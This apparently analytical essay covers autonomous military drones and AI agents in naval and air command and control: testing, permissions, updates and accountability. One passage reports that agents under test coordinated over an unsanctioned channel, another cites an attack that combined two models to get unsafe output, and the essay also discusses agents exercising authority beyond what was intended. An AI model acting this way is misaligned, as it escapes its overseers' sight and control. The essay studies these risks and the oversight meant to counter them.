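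The towboat captain was the first to feel that something was wrong, but he could not take control of the drone. The operator who could send it commands was on the dock. In the simulation, it might take hours to get an answer from somebody with the authority to give one, but this captain had only moments. The other two captains could help because they saw what was happening and controlled their own boats, which is a simple example of self-synchronisation. The new button should prevent the same mistake, but a stop control aboard the towboat would also help if a drone switched on for some other reason.

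In July, drone boats from rival companies Saronic and BlackSea collided in another test. Reuters reported in August that one boat stalled and that, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) described this as apparently the first high-profile accidental collision between two drone vessels.

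A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents involved human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. That fits the account of a mistaken command in June, since the operator's error explains why the drone received the command but not why it could act on it while under tow. For July, the published accounts don't establish whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, or detected it and failed to avoid it. A failure to detect would call for better sensors or software to interpret them, while a failure to avoid would call for better navigation software or a way to stop every boat at once.

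Two sources told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit has since indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris says it stands behind the safety of its product. The Navy declined to comment to Reuters on either incident.

The problems weren't confined to one supplier. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, described an exercise with drone boats that ran Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. Personnel were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

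These reports don't give the number of successful tests, so they are weak evidence of how often the boats fail. Tests are also partly meant to find faults. But the June incident endangered a man in a harbour before the planned test had properly begun, and without any enemy jamming. Ukraine's naval drones, which Reuters says have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are mostly remote-controlled. Remote control makes coordination easier because a person steers each boat, but every boat then needs a link and an operator.

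### Software from different makers

In the June test, one company built the boats, two others supplied competing autonomy software, and people on the dock and in the towboats had to work with the combination. Connecting systems like these one pair at a time quickly becomes expensive. Six systems would need 15 translators, one for each pair. With a common message format, each system would need only one, for a total of six.

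Units can share a message format but interpret the same command differently. When told to stop, one boat might put its engine in neutral, while another might hold its position, which requires the engine to run. Both would acknowledge the message, and both would probably pass a simple compatibility test in open water. Under tow, however, the first boat would be safe and the second might capsize the towboat.

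Testers therefore need to check what each machine does when it is under tow, stalled, short of fuel or out of contact. The Pentagon's orchestrator competition assesses how well software integrates different vehicles. An integration test that left out these conditions would miss the kind of failure that capsized the towboat. People nearby also need to know what state the machine is in. A captain who can see that a drone is in autonomous mode can cut the rope or move away, even if his boat can't exchange data with it.

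### Testing fighters with uncrewed aircraft

Fighters and uncrewed jets are harder to coordinate than boats, because they may have to protect each other and can't always take turns. Even if a command centre directs the uncrewed jets, one of the options CSIS compared, the fighter pilots still have to fly among them.

The closest case in the simulation is an F/A-18 with the most advanced hypothetical drone. With the settings for mixed teams, this pair took about 45 hours and had a mission risk of 72%, compared with about 46 hours and 74% for two F/A-18s with the same settings. In the model, at least, replacing one pilot with a very capable drone made almost no difference, but inexperience and interruptions made a large difference.

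A good trial would test whether this is also true in the air. Pilots could fly the same mission repeatedly with an uncrewed jet, while a comparison group flew it with an unfamiliar human partner. On some flights, testers would cut the link or change the plan without warning. They would count how often both aircraft went after the same target, how often neither did, how many messages went unanswered, and how often the pilot had to turn to avoid the other aircraft. A demonstration in which an uncrewed jet obeys a pilot and hits a target wouldn't measure any of these. If mistakes fell as quickly with the machine as with the human partner, an air force could treat the problem mainly as one of training. If they leveled off at a higher rate with the machine, more practice wouldn't be enough, and engineers would have to change the information the machine sends the pilot or how it responds.

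## What changes when the node is a software module?

The naval officer's search has relied on the orchestrator, a subordinate node that never leaves her ship. Suppose her staff now adds three software agents, programs that each choose their own steps toward an assigned goal. A picture agent merges radar and camera reports into one chart of the sea, a fuel agent tracks endurance and repairs, and a search agent proposes where to look next.

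### Copies without a fixed place

A copy of the picture agent starts with all the skills and faults of the original, but the two diverge if they keep memories. After a day of watching different waters, they may answer the same question differently, even with the same version number.

Because an agent isn't tied to one computer, a copy of the orchestrator ashore can take over if the ship's computer fails. But if only the link fails, the shore copy receives no messages, treats the ship's copy as lost and starts assigning aircraft. The ship's copy is still running, so the six aircraft receive orders from both. Engineers call this a split brain. An expiring permission, like the one that limits how long the aircraft may search, can prevent it. The shore copy keeps renewing the ship's copy's permission to assign aircraft, and takes over only after that permission expires. The drawback is that if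 the link stays broken, the copy nearest the officer can no longer assign aircraft.

An engineer can change every copy of a software agent with one update, which no commander can do with human crews. An agent can act only through its permissions, which are the accounts, keys and connections that let it read a database, send a message or give an aircraft a new task.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists seven properties that make such agents hard to test, most of which also make them useful.

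| Property | What it could look like in the sea search |
|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The picture agent carries yesterday's conclusions into today's watch |
| Flexible objectives | The search agent starts to favour quick sweeps because earlier ones ran late |
| Expanding integration | Somebody connects a coastguard database after the tests have finished |
| Open-ended actions | The fuel agent asks an allied ship to refuel an aircraft, which nobody had foreseen |
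| Active search for information | The picture agent chooses which aircraft to ask for images |
| Accumulating randomness | A small difference at step one leads to a different plan by step twenty |
| Delegation to other agents | The search agent hands the weather forecast to a helper and gets ordinary sentences back |

### Choosing the sources is part of the decision

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains the common picture for a group of warships. It looks for gaps, chooses which radar, aircraft or allied network to query, and updates the picture. Richard and colleagues argue that choosing what to query gives the agent decision rights, even if nobody decided to delegate them, because the choice determines what information the commander has to reason with.

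Suppose the officer must recommend a route for the convoy. The picture agent has asked three aircraft for fresh radar sweeps, but aircraft 6 was slow to reply, so the north-eastern corner of the chart shows a two-hour-old sweep. No vessels appear there, so she recommends the north-eastern route. The agent has affected her decision by determining which dangers she could see.

Human staffs also filter what a commander sees. An intelligence officer who reads forty reports and briefs the commander on three influences the decisions that follow. But the commander knows roughly how that officer works and can ask what he left out. People who rely on a software agent need a similar way to check what it omitted. If the agent compiles a chart, the chart could show the age of the data in each part of the sea and list the sources the agent did not query. The officer using the chart could also regain some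 control over the selection by naming sources that the agent must always use.

The agent's freedom to choose sources also complicates testing. If testers switch off one radar to see how that affects the picture, the agent may turn to different sources. Two things have then changed at once, and the testers can't easily tell which made the picture worse.

The agent's memory causes a similar problem when the watch changes. The relieving officer inherits a chart that labels contact 14 as a fishing boat. That label may come from a clear photograph or from the agent's guess that vessels in those waters usually fish. Richard and colleagues note that the agent may pass on both kinds of entry without distinguishing them. Current practice doesn't call for a new test here either, because nobody has changed the software.

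### The conversations an orchestrator replaces

In another of the paper's scenarios, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents and merges their answers. The plan can fail even when each answer is sound, because the subagents assumed different positions and timings. In a human headquarters, the supply officer would probably have noticed the mismatch while talking to the operations officer. Richard and colleagues observe that this checking disappears when an orchestrating agent takes over the exchange.

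The officer's own agents could fail in the same way. The fuel agent assumes that an aircraft takes off at 1 p.m. with four hours of fuel, so the aircraft must land by 5. The search agent assumes a 2 p.m. takeoff and plans for the aircraft to finish its last strip at 5.30. Each agent is right on its own assumption, but the merged plan has the aircraft searching for half an hour after its fuel has run out.

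Designers can make each agent submit its assumptions as data, such as the take-off time and the number of aircraft, and use a simple program to block a merge when those assumptions conflict. The program checks only the assumptions someone thought to list, while a supply officer can also notice something unlisted and ask why the plan needs it. If a plan would be hard to reverse, it is probably worth having two people from different parts of the staff talk it through, even if the software finished in seconds.

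### CSIS's three designs for a staff

Some researchers want to redesign the headquarters staff around agents rather than add a few agents to the existing one. Most Western headquarters still divide their work into numbered sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, supply and so on. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen of CSIS argues that headquarters have grown with each new domain of war until extra people add more coordination work than help. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (2025), Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three smaller staffs.

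| Design | What the agents do | What the people do | Where it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | One agent works for each staff section, and the agents exchange results | Small teams review each agent's output | The links between agents |
| Relational | Rival groups of agents each write a complete plan | A "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses | The switcher, who may be overloaded, poorly trained or dead |
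| Adaptive | A planning agent drafts, and operations agents send back corrections as conditions change | A small staff steers the planning agent | The data links that carry the corrections |

For instance, a commander with a relational staff who has to defend an area could ask one group of agents for a plan to wear the enemy down as it advances, and another for a plan to spoil the enemy's attack with an early strike. Within seconds the commander would have two full plans to compare, but would need enough experience to ask for the right two.

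Jensen and Strohmeyer tested each design on paper against three Chinese campaigns. These are the average scores:

| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Long-range strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Amphibious landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |

The study concludes that the adaptive staff is the best design, based on scores from three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It gave the models descriptions of the designs and campaigns and repeated the same prompts to collect 90 scores for each design. Experienced officers developed and criticised the ideas in three workshops, but no staff of any design planned a campaign. Because the 90 scores came from repeated prompts to three models, they aren't independent opinions, and the statistically significant differences show only that the models consistently scored some descriptions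 higher than others.

The results are also less consistent than the conclusion suggests. The relational staff scored highest in the landing, although the list of key findings puts the adaptive staff first across all scenarios. The adaptive staff's overall average is given as 4.39, but its three campaign averages come to 4.23 if each campaign counts equally. The scores compare the new designs only with each other, so they can't show that any of them would beat the staff with numbered sections.

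*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, CSIS's summary of Jensen and Strohmeyer's study, discloses that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office supported the work. Strohmeyer works for the company Scale AI. Neither fact makes the designs bad. The study's most useful recommendation is to run several years of war games in which rival staff designs face the same threats, which would supply the evidence missing from the scores.

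### Three checkers and one model

Agents that check each other's work may all miss the same faults, just as one model asked repeatedly may repeat its mistakes. Suppose three checkers examine a plan and each misses 10% of its faults. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the checkers are copies of one model, their misses may coincide, and that probability could be as high as 10%.

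Real copies probably fall between these extremes, because a model can give different answers to the same question, so one copy may catch a fault that another misses by chance. Suppose a fraction *c* of all faults gets past every copy, and their other misses are independent. All three then miss a fault with probability *c* + (1 − *c*) × ((0.1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*))³.

| Faults that no copy can catch | Faults that get past all three copies |
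|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

Even if only 1% of faults get past every copy, three copies together miss over ten times as many faults as three independent checkers would. Adding copies hardly helps, since a hundred would still miss that 1%.

A single bug can affect every node that runs the same program, which undermines the voting schemes that protect a group from false reports.

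Richard and colleagues suggest buying models from different suppliers for this reason. This should help, but models from rival companies may have learned from much the same text and share some blind spots. Testers can measure the overlap by planting 1,000 known faults in a set of plans. If two checkers each miss 100 and their errors are independent, they should have about 10 misses in common. If they have 60 in common, the second checker catches only 40 of the 100 faults the first missed, instead of about 90. It may be better to buy a different kind of checker than another model. For example, a short program that adds up fuel won't make a language model's mistakes, although it can't judge a plan.

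### The Air Force's decision sprints

The U.S. Air Force has tested software modules with working battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from consoles, in two-week experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force divides C2 into 52 kinds of decision, and each sprint in 2025 focused on one of them. Developers wrote a module for that kind of decision while sitting near the people who would use it.

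ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that the first sprint had four industry teams and one Air Force team. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools, to provide a baseline. The next two sprints each had six industry teams and one military team, and the Air Force released some numbers.

| Sprint | Task | People alone | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | About 10 minutes | Under 10 seconds, with about as many errors as people |
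| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, with 97% viable for the best system |

There is little doubt that the software was fast, but it is less clear how much it sped up the work. The 10-minute figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* comes from one airman who took part. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme team, says the machines were 16 times faster. Going from 10 minutes to 10 seconds would be 60 times faster, so he and the airman were evidently timing different things.

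Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that two companies' modules each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An operator reviewing all of one module's solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice she looks at the top of a ranked list, so whoever wrote the ranking rule has made much of the choice. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the sprints, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always be the final decision-maker, but that person may only be choosing among the first three solutions on the list.

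An equal error rate for people and software also doesn't show how many of the module's errors an operator will catch. She will catch many if she and the module make different mistakes, but few if they make the same ones or if a ranking presented with confidence makes her judge less carefully. The published figures don't include how much their mistakes overlap, which matters here just as it does between two copies of a model.

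The most striking comparison, 97% against 48%, is between the best machine and typical human performance. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force public affairs article, attributes the figures to Ohlund but gives neither the number of plans nor the criteria for calling one viable. Organisers had to add weather effects such as airfield closures by hand. One battle manager described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions", a good start that people had to improve. It would be more useful to know how good those plans were after she and her colleagues had improved them, and how long that took.

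The Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2, so the companies were not evaluating their own work. But the Air Force ran the experiments, measured them and announced the results itself.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several tools in one experiment, called MASH. Plans built on conflicting assumptions should start to appear at this stage, because each module may have passed its own sprint. Ohlund reported faster decisions but said that analysis of the data was continuing (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*).

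### What it would take to trust an agent

Doing well for two weeks in Las Vegas doesn't show that a module will do well in a war six months later. Engineers justify such a prediction with an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part for agents, because the agent in service may no longer be the one that testers examined.

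They reviewed 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what these practices take for granted and found eight assumptions, such as that evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change. All eight are weaker for agents. In their place they derive ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support. For the picture agent, this would mean at least the following:

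1. Testers define the job and its limits, such as merging reports from up to ten aircraft in waters with ordinary fishing traffic.
2. They judge the agent's steps as well as its answer. A correct chart counts as a failure if the agent built it from a source it had no right to use.
3. Engineers write rules for the most dangerous actions, and a separate program blocks any action that breaks them before it takes effect.
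4. Testers run the same scenario many times from the same starting memory, to learn how much the results normally vary.
5. They test the whole group of agents, and do so again whenever somebody adds or replaces one.
6. They show that a correction reaches every copy, and everything that relied on the mistake, in time to matter.

The fourth step takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose the agent produces a good chart in 80 of 100 runs before deployment and 72 of 100 a month later. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. With 1,000 runs each time, the same percentages would leave little doubt that the agent had got worse.

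Richard and colleagues argue for testing the whole group, citing an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3% of the time, but succeeded 43% of the time when he combined them. They add that the experiment did not involve a command system.

The paper has no experiments of its own. It covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already do some of what it finds missing. The dozen experts interviewed came from the authors' personal contacts. The paper also doesn't address whether a person can supervise the agent effectively, which is at least as uncertain as the questions it does cover.

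In *Cognitive Superiority*, Norlander (2026) makes a respectable case against constraining agents too tightly. He argues that an orchestrator with a fixed model of its mission will fail badly when events don't fit the model. He relies on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls. Norlander wants systems to revise their own models while only people hold command. He offers theory but no trials, and systems that keep revising themselves are the hardest to test. A reasonable compromise is to let the picture agent revise its view of the sea freely, but keep the rules that limit its actions fixed and inaccessible to it.

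### Updates as orders

The Air Force hopes to replace modules often. DefenseScoop reports that one of its generals is pushing for "disposable software" that the service could swap whenever something better appeared. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a sprint in which competing companies' programs ran on a government-owned orchestrator. This arrangement keeps the Air Force from depending on one supplier, but it also means that the software under a commander's control may change at short notice.

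Suppose an engineer decides that the aircraft should treat a vessel as odd after it has stopped for five minutes instead of ten. The officer's order to look closely only at vessels that behave oddly stays the same, but the aircraft now inspect perhaps twice as many boats and burn fuel she was saving for the night watch. The engineer has in effect given six aircraft a new order, though he may never have heard of the convoy.

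An update that changes how machines carry out a standing order should need approval from someone who could have issued that order. Before approving it, that officer could run the new version alongside the old one on live reports, without letting the new version act, and see where the two differ. She would also need a way to restore the old version. An aircraft that is out of contact will miss the update, so for a while the same order will mean ten minutes on that aircraft and five on the rest. Each report should therefore include the software version that produced it.

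Version control, the practice of recording every change to a program, covers only part of this. It usually tracks code, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, connections and memory. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping an unchanged copy of the agent that testers approved, and periodically giving the copy and the agent in service the same live reports. If their answers diverge, the agent in service has changed, even if its version number is the same.

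### Permissions, identity and recall

Giving a software agent a permission delegates a decision right to it, even if the person who sets up the account considers this administrative work. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander meant to grant it. A sailor with a key to the armoury, by contrast, knows that he may not open it whenever he likes.

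Permissions can also be too coarse. In one example, an agent that may reassign units can harmlessly move a maintenance team, but the same permission lets it move the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack starts. A useful rule would let the agent move support units freely but require approval for any unit with a current protective task. The checking program would then need data on which units have such tasks.

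Plans that cross several commands make this harder. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Air Force battle managers have no authority to carry out space or cyber operations. A module may still recommend a plan that combines a bomber, a satellite and a cyber attack. If it runs with the rights of whoever opened it, it can't execute the whole plan, and there will be pressure to give it a more powerful account that belongs to nobody. It would be safer to send each part of the plan to the person with authority over it.

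Every copy of a software agent needs its own identity. If twenty copies of a search agent share one account, the log will show that "the search agent" retasked an aircraft, but not which copy did it, what was in its memory or who had instructed it. An officer couldn't switch off the faulty copy without stopping the other nineteen, and an investigator would struggle to establish who was responsible for the result. When an agent creates a helper, the helper should get its own identity and only the permissions its task needs.

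Software agents may use connections that aren't on their permitted list. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that software agents under test had coordinated with each other over an unsanctioned channel. If the officer relies on three agents to check a plan independently, her staff should inspect the network traffic as well as the settings.

Correcting false information can be harder than revoking a permission. Suppose she learns that aircraft 3 has been sending false positions since noon, and deletes its reports. By then the search agent has stored the conclusion that the northern strip is clear, and the fuel agent has stood down a reserve aircraft based on that conclusion. Neither entry mentions aircraft 3. She can find them only if each agent recorded, when it stored a conclusion, which reports the conclusion was based on. Richard and colleagues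 say that few systems in service do this.

A commander's staff could rehearse correcting a false report by planting one, withdrawing it an hour later and timing how long it takes until no copy of the agent relies on it. If that takes twenty minutes, an agent shouldn't be allowed to do anything irreversible based on a report less than twenty minutes old unless a second source confirms it.

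## Who holds authority and answers for what a machine does?

If someone dies because nobody withdrew a false report in time, investigators will want to know who had the authority to act on the report, who was responsible for checking it, and who is accountable for the death. Armed forces usually give authority, responsibility and accountability to the same officer, but a machine can take on part of one without the others.

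### What a commander can hand over

Authority is the right to decide and give orders. Responsibility is the duty to make sure a job gets done or to prevent some harm. Accountability is the obligation to explain the result to a superior or a court and accept the consequences. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, lists these three as things a commander has, and making decisions and leading as things a commander does.

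An officer can give a machine some authority by granting it decision rights. When she lets an aircraft choose its own height, its choice stands unless she changes it. She can also assign it a task, but that doesn't make it responsible in the way a human subordinate would be. A subordinate who accepts a task knows that neglecting it would be his fault. If an aircraft misses half the strip it was assigned, it has either broken down or followed poor instructions.

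People remain accountable for what a machine does. An autonomous aircraft can log what it sensed and did, and the log may be more accurate than a tired pilot's memory, but the aircraft cannot be meaningfully reprimanded or tried. When a captain delegates a decision to a lieutenant, both may have to answer for the result. If the captain delegates it to a machine instead, there is no lieutenant to hold accountable, so investigators also have to examine the people who built and approved the machine.

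### A fishing boat reported as hostile

Suppose the picture agent on the officer's ship compares every vessel with photographs of known minelayers. In the developer's tests, it flagged 95% of the minelayers and 2% of the fishing boats. The search area contains one minelayer and 100 fishing boats. The agent flags a boat with round objects on its deck and labels it "hostile, 95%". A sailor at the console has 40 seconds to look at the picture before the next report arrives, and passes the report on. The officer tells a patrol ship that the boat is hostile, and the ship's captain opens fire, killing two fishermen. The round objects were floats for fishing nets.

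The software catches 95% of minelayers, but the officer needed to know the chance that a flagged boat is a minelayer. With 100 fishing boats and one minelayer, the software will flag on average two fishing boats and 0.95 minelayers, so that chance was 0.95 ÷ 2.95, or about 32%.

| Person | Could have known | Could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The 2% rate of false alarms, and that few test photographs showed floats on deck | Replaced the label with "possible match" and displayed the false-alarm rate |
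| Approving officer | The test results, and roughly how many boats fish in these waters | Demanded tests with local boats, or approved the software for searching but not for identifying targets |
| Operator | What the photograph showed | Reported the boat as unconfirmed and asked for a second aircraft to look |
| Commander | How many fishing boats were present, and how rushed the operator was | Required a second look before anyone called a boat hostile |

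The patrol ship's captain also had a last chance to check, by moving closer or hailing the boat.

Preventing the deaths required no special insight, but each person in the table had only some of the facts. The developer knew the error rate but had never heard of these waters, while the commander could see the fishing fleet but had never read the test report. The approving officer was best placed to combine these facts and should probably carry the most blame for the misleading label. An inquiry that starts with the last people to handle the report could easily blame the operator, who had the least time and information.

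The commander remains accountable for the search as a whole. She has to explain why her staff treated a label as an identification, though that doesn't make her the person most to blame.

New Pentagon rules cover part of the developer's responsibility. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, developers have been fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that they generate or modify with AI. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. In the fishing-boat case, investigators could learn from that record that the test photographs contained few boats with floats. The record would not make the developer responsible for somebody else's decision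 to use the software in crowded waters.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding of a weapon system, and enough power over it, to be responsible for its effects. The idea grew out of a fear that autonomous weapons might operate over a wide area for a long time without a supervisor to consult. It has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues take four usual conditions from the work of Ekelhof and Eklund:

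1. Operators have enough training and experience to make informed decisions about the system, and it gives them clear and reliable information.
2. A person can step in to change the system's settings, switch it off or stop an attack on a particular target, and has enough time to understand what is happening first.
3. Designers have built and tested the system thoroughly enough for it to behave predictably and reliably.
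4. A framework of accountability covers the system from its design to its retirement.

In the fishing-boat case, people made every decision to pass on the report and to shoot, and any of them could have stopped. The first condition still failed because the label misled everyone who read it. Forty seconds may or may not have been enough to meet the second. The third failed because nobody had tested the software on boats like this one. Having a person "in the loop" is therefore much weaker than meaningful human control, though officials often present it as the same thing.

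The United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This lets the amount of control vary with the situation, which is sensible because a weapon that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than one in a town. It also leaves each government free to decide how much control is appropriate in its own context.

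### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that control conflicts with autonomy, and that it makes little sense to buy an autonomous system and then hold it back so that someone can supervise every step. Under their proposal, a commander keeps authority over the mission and its outcome, and delegates execution to machines through the commander's intent, within limits that testers have certified. A machine that receives a mission may divide it and delegate the parts to other machines.

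Part of their case depends on defining control narrowly, as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has direct oversight and can intervene. Of the four conditions they list, only the second requires contact with the machine while it is working. Engineers and trainers can satisfy the other three before it is deployed, and meaningful human command would also require those three.

The larger change is in who answers for a mistake. Meaningful human control depends on whether an individual could understand and override the machine. Hepworth and colleagues would instead rely on the whole team's controls and norms, and hold the military unit accountable. Armed forces already have orders, training standards and investigations that work this way. But military courts try individuals, and making a whole unit accountable can easily leave no one in it to answer for a mistake. In the fishing-boat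 case, the unit also wouldn't include the developer or the approving officer, who had the best chances to prevent the mistake.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a story about an evacuation in which a ground vehicle loses its link, switches to a failsafe mode "at a higher level of autonomy" and takes the longer detour. If the vehicle had hit a mine before its message reached the commander, he would have had to answer for a route he had neither chosen nor known about. The engineers who decided that a lost link should widen the vehicle's authority would have had more influence on the route than he did.

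If a permission expires, the machine may do less the longer it is out of contact. Giving a vehicle more authority when it loses contact is defensible if it is carrying a casualty who will die if it stops, but doing the same for a weapon would be reckless, because an enemy could loosen the weapon's restraints by jamming its communications.

### Devitt's directives and Synthesized Command and Control

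Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, with a more cautious meaning. According to Hepworth and colleagues, she aimed to fix the accountability weaknesses of meaningful human control without requiring constant intervention.

One of Devitt's advance control directives might allow the picture agent to label a boat hostile only when two different sensors agree. The commander who signed it would be accountable for that rule, and investigators could read exactly what the commander had authorised. Delegation through intent covers many more situations, including ones nobody listed in advance, but it leaves more room to dispute whether the commander had authorised a particular act. Forces that care most about clear accountability should prefer Devitt's directives for weapons, and can use delegation through intent for route-finding.

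In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by the U.S. National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose SYNTHComm, a framework that builds the commander's intent, operational constraints and governance mechanisms into the AI system itself. They think occasional human intervention is too weak a safeguard, and want rules that apply continuously and shape the system's behaviour as conditions change. They argue that this can preserve human authority, support accountability and keep the machine's speed.

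A program that checks every action against a rule is a good safeguard, and the separate checking program described for software agents works the same way. But a rule that runs continuously still contains only the judgment people had when they wrote it, so it enforces human authority better than it exercises it. The picture agent could check a thousand times an hour that a boat matches its stored description of a minelayer without anyone considering whether the supposed mines are fishing floats.

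### When nobody foresaw the case

All three proposals give a machine its authority beforehand, and critics can object that no commander foresees everything. Suppose a directive permits an armed aircraft to attack a boat that is dropping mines in the convoy's path. The aircraft finds such a boat, but the boat's crew has just picked up a dozen survivors from a sunken ferry. The commander would have held fire, but she didn't write an exception for survivors because she never thought she would need one.

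The usual argument against requiring continuous human control is that it is impossible without a communications link. Hepworth and colleagues cite Baltzer and others on this point, and add that constant supervision requires a permanent connection, which gives an enemy more to attack. Decisions may also be made too quickly for a person to intervene.

The reply is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. If nobody can supervise the aircraft or foresee what it will find, the commander may have no acceptable way to send it armed. Gunners have always lost control of a shell once they fire it. People accept this partly because the shell lands within a minute or so in a place the gunners chose, so the gunners can form a fair idea of what it will hit. An aircraft that spends hours looking for a target has much longer to meet something unexpected.

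The longer an aircraft has permission to attack, the more likely it is to meet a situation its instructions don't cover. Suppose this happens once in every 50 hours of flight, on average. The chance is then about 0.3% if the permission lasts ten minutes and about 18% if it lasts ten hours. A smaller area and a narrower list of targets would lower the chance further. A force can also combine the approaches, with a person approving attacks while the link works and a short directive covering the minutes after it fails. When a case fits no rule, the machine should hold fire. The force may lose a ship as a result if the boat is about to lay a mine, and the commander has to accept this risk in advance as well.

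### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Some philosophers and lawyers think autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does serious harm and nobody is fairly to blame. They hold that a person is to blame only if they could have foreseen and prevented the harm. A complicated machine may act in a way that its developers, testers and commander could not have foreseen, and the machine can't bear the blame. There might then be nobody to blame for some deaths, even though a soldier who made the same choice would have been. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) gives a practical reason for this worry: a person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

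Hepworth and colleagues reject the argument. A hierarchy of control and a series of human decisions lead up to every deployment, so in their view "a chain of responsibility is always present". They also say the debate has focused on what autonomous weapons might do in theory, and that it would be hard to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use.

They are right that people always make decisions along the way, including writing the software, approving it and sending it out. Defenders of the gap accept this, but argue that not everyone involved necessarily knew enough to deserve blame for the result. A list of decisions can't settle that. In the fishing-boat case, tracing the chain of decisions is useful because the 2% error rate was available to everyone in it, so investigators can show what each person overlooked. If the software had passed every sensible test and then failed on a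 pattern of sunlight that no one had ever recorded, the same chain might include nobody at fault.

Real gaps in responsibility are probably rarer than the argument suggests, and they don't last. If six aircraft make permitted passes over one boat and frighten its crew into capsizing, the aircraft's designers may truthfully say that no one expected it. After the inquiry, the danger is foreseeable, and whoever deploys the same software unchanged is to blame if it happens again.

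Armed forces can also assign accountability without first finding someone at fault. A navy may relieve a captain of command if his ship runs aground while he is asleep, because he was responsible for running it safely. A force could likewise name one person before each deployment to answer for what the machines do. That person would have to explain the fishermen's deaths, and so would have a strong reason to ask about error rates beforehand. This is fair only if the person can refuse to deploy the system, since otherwise they would be a scapegoat.

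### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including those of armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes through the Congressional Research Service.

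That wording leaves open whether a person must approve each target. An official could find it appropriate for a commander to exercise her judgment only once, when she sends the weapon out. The 2023 version is 24 pages long, up from 15. Breaking Defense reports that it added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to concerns including accountability.

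Outsiders can't easily tell how well the review process works. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on reviews of any particular weapon. Secrecy about weapons is normal, but it leaves the public with little assurance that anyone has answered for the approval.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the wording above is from the 2023 version.

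The memorandum gives some idea of what an update should contain. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". AI must also be controllable, which the memorandum defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Read strictly, that requirement would be hard to reconcile with a weapon that keeps attacking without a communications link. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but in a sentence about free speech, surveillance and privacy that doesn't mention mistaken attacks.

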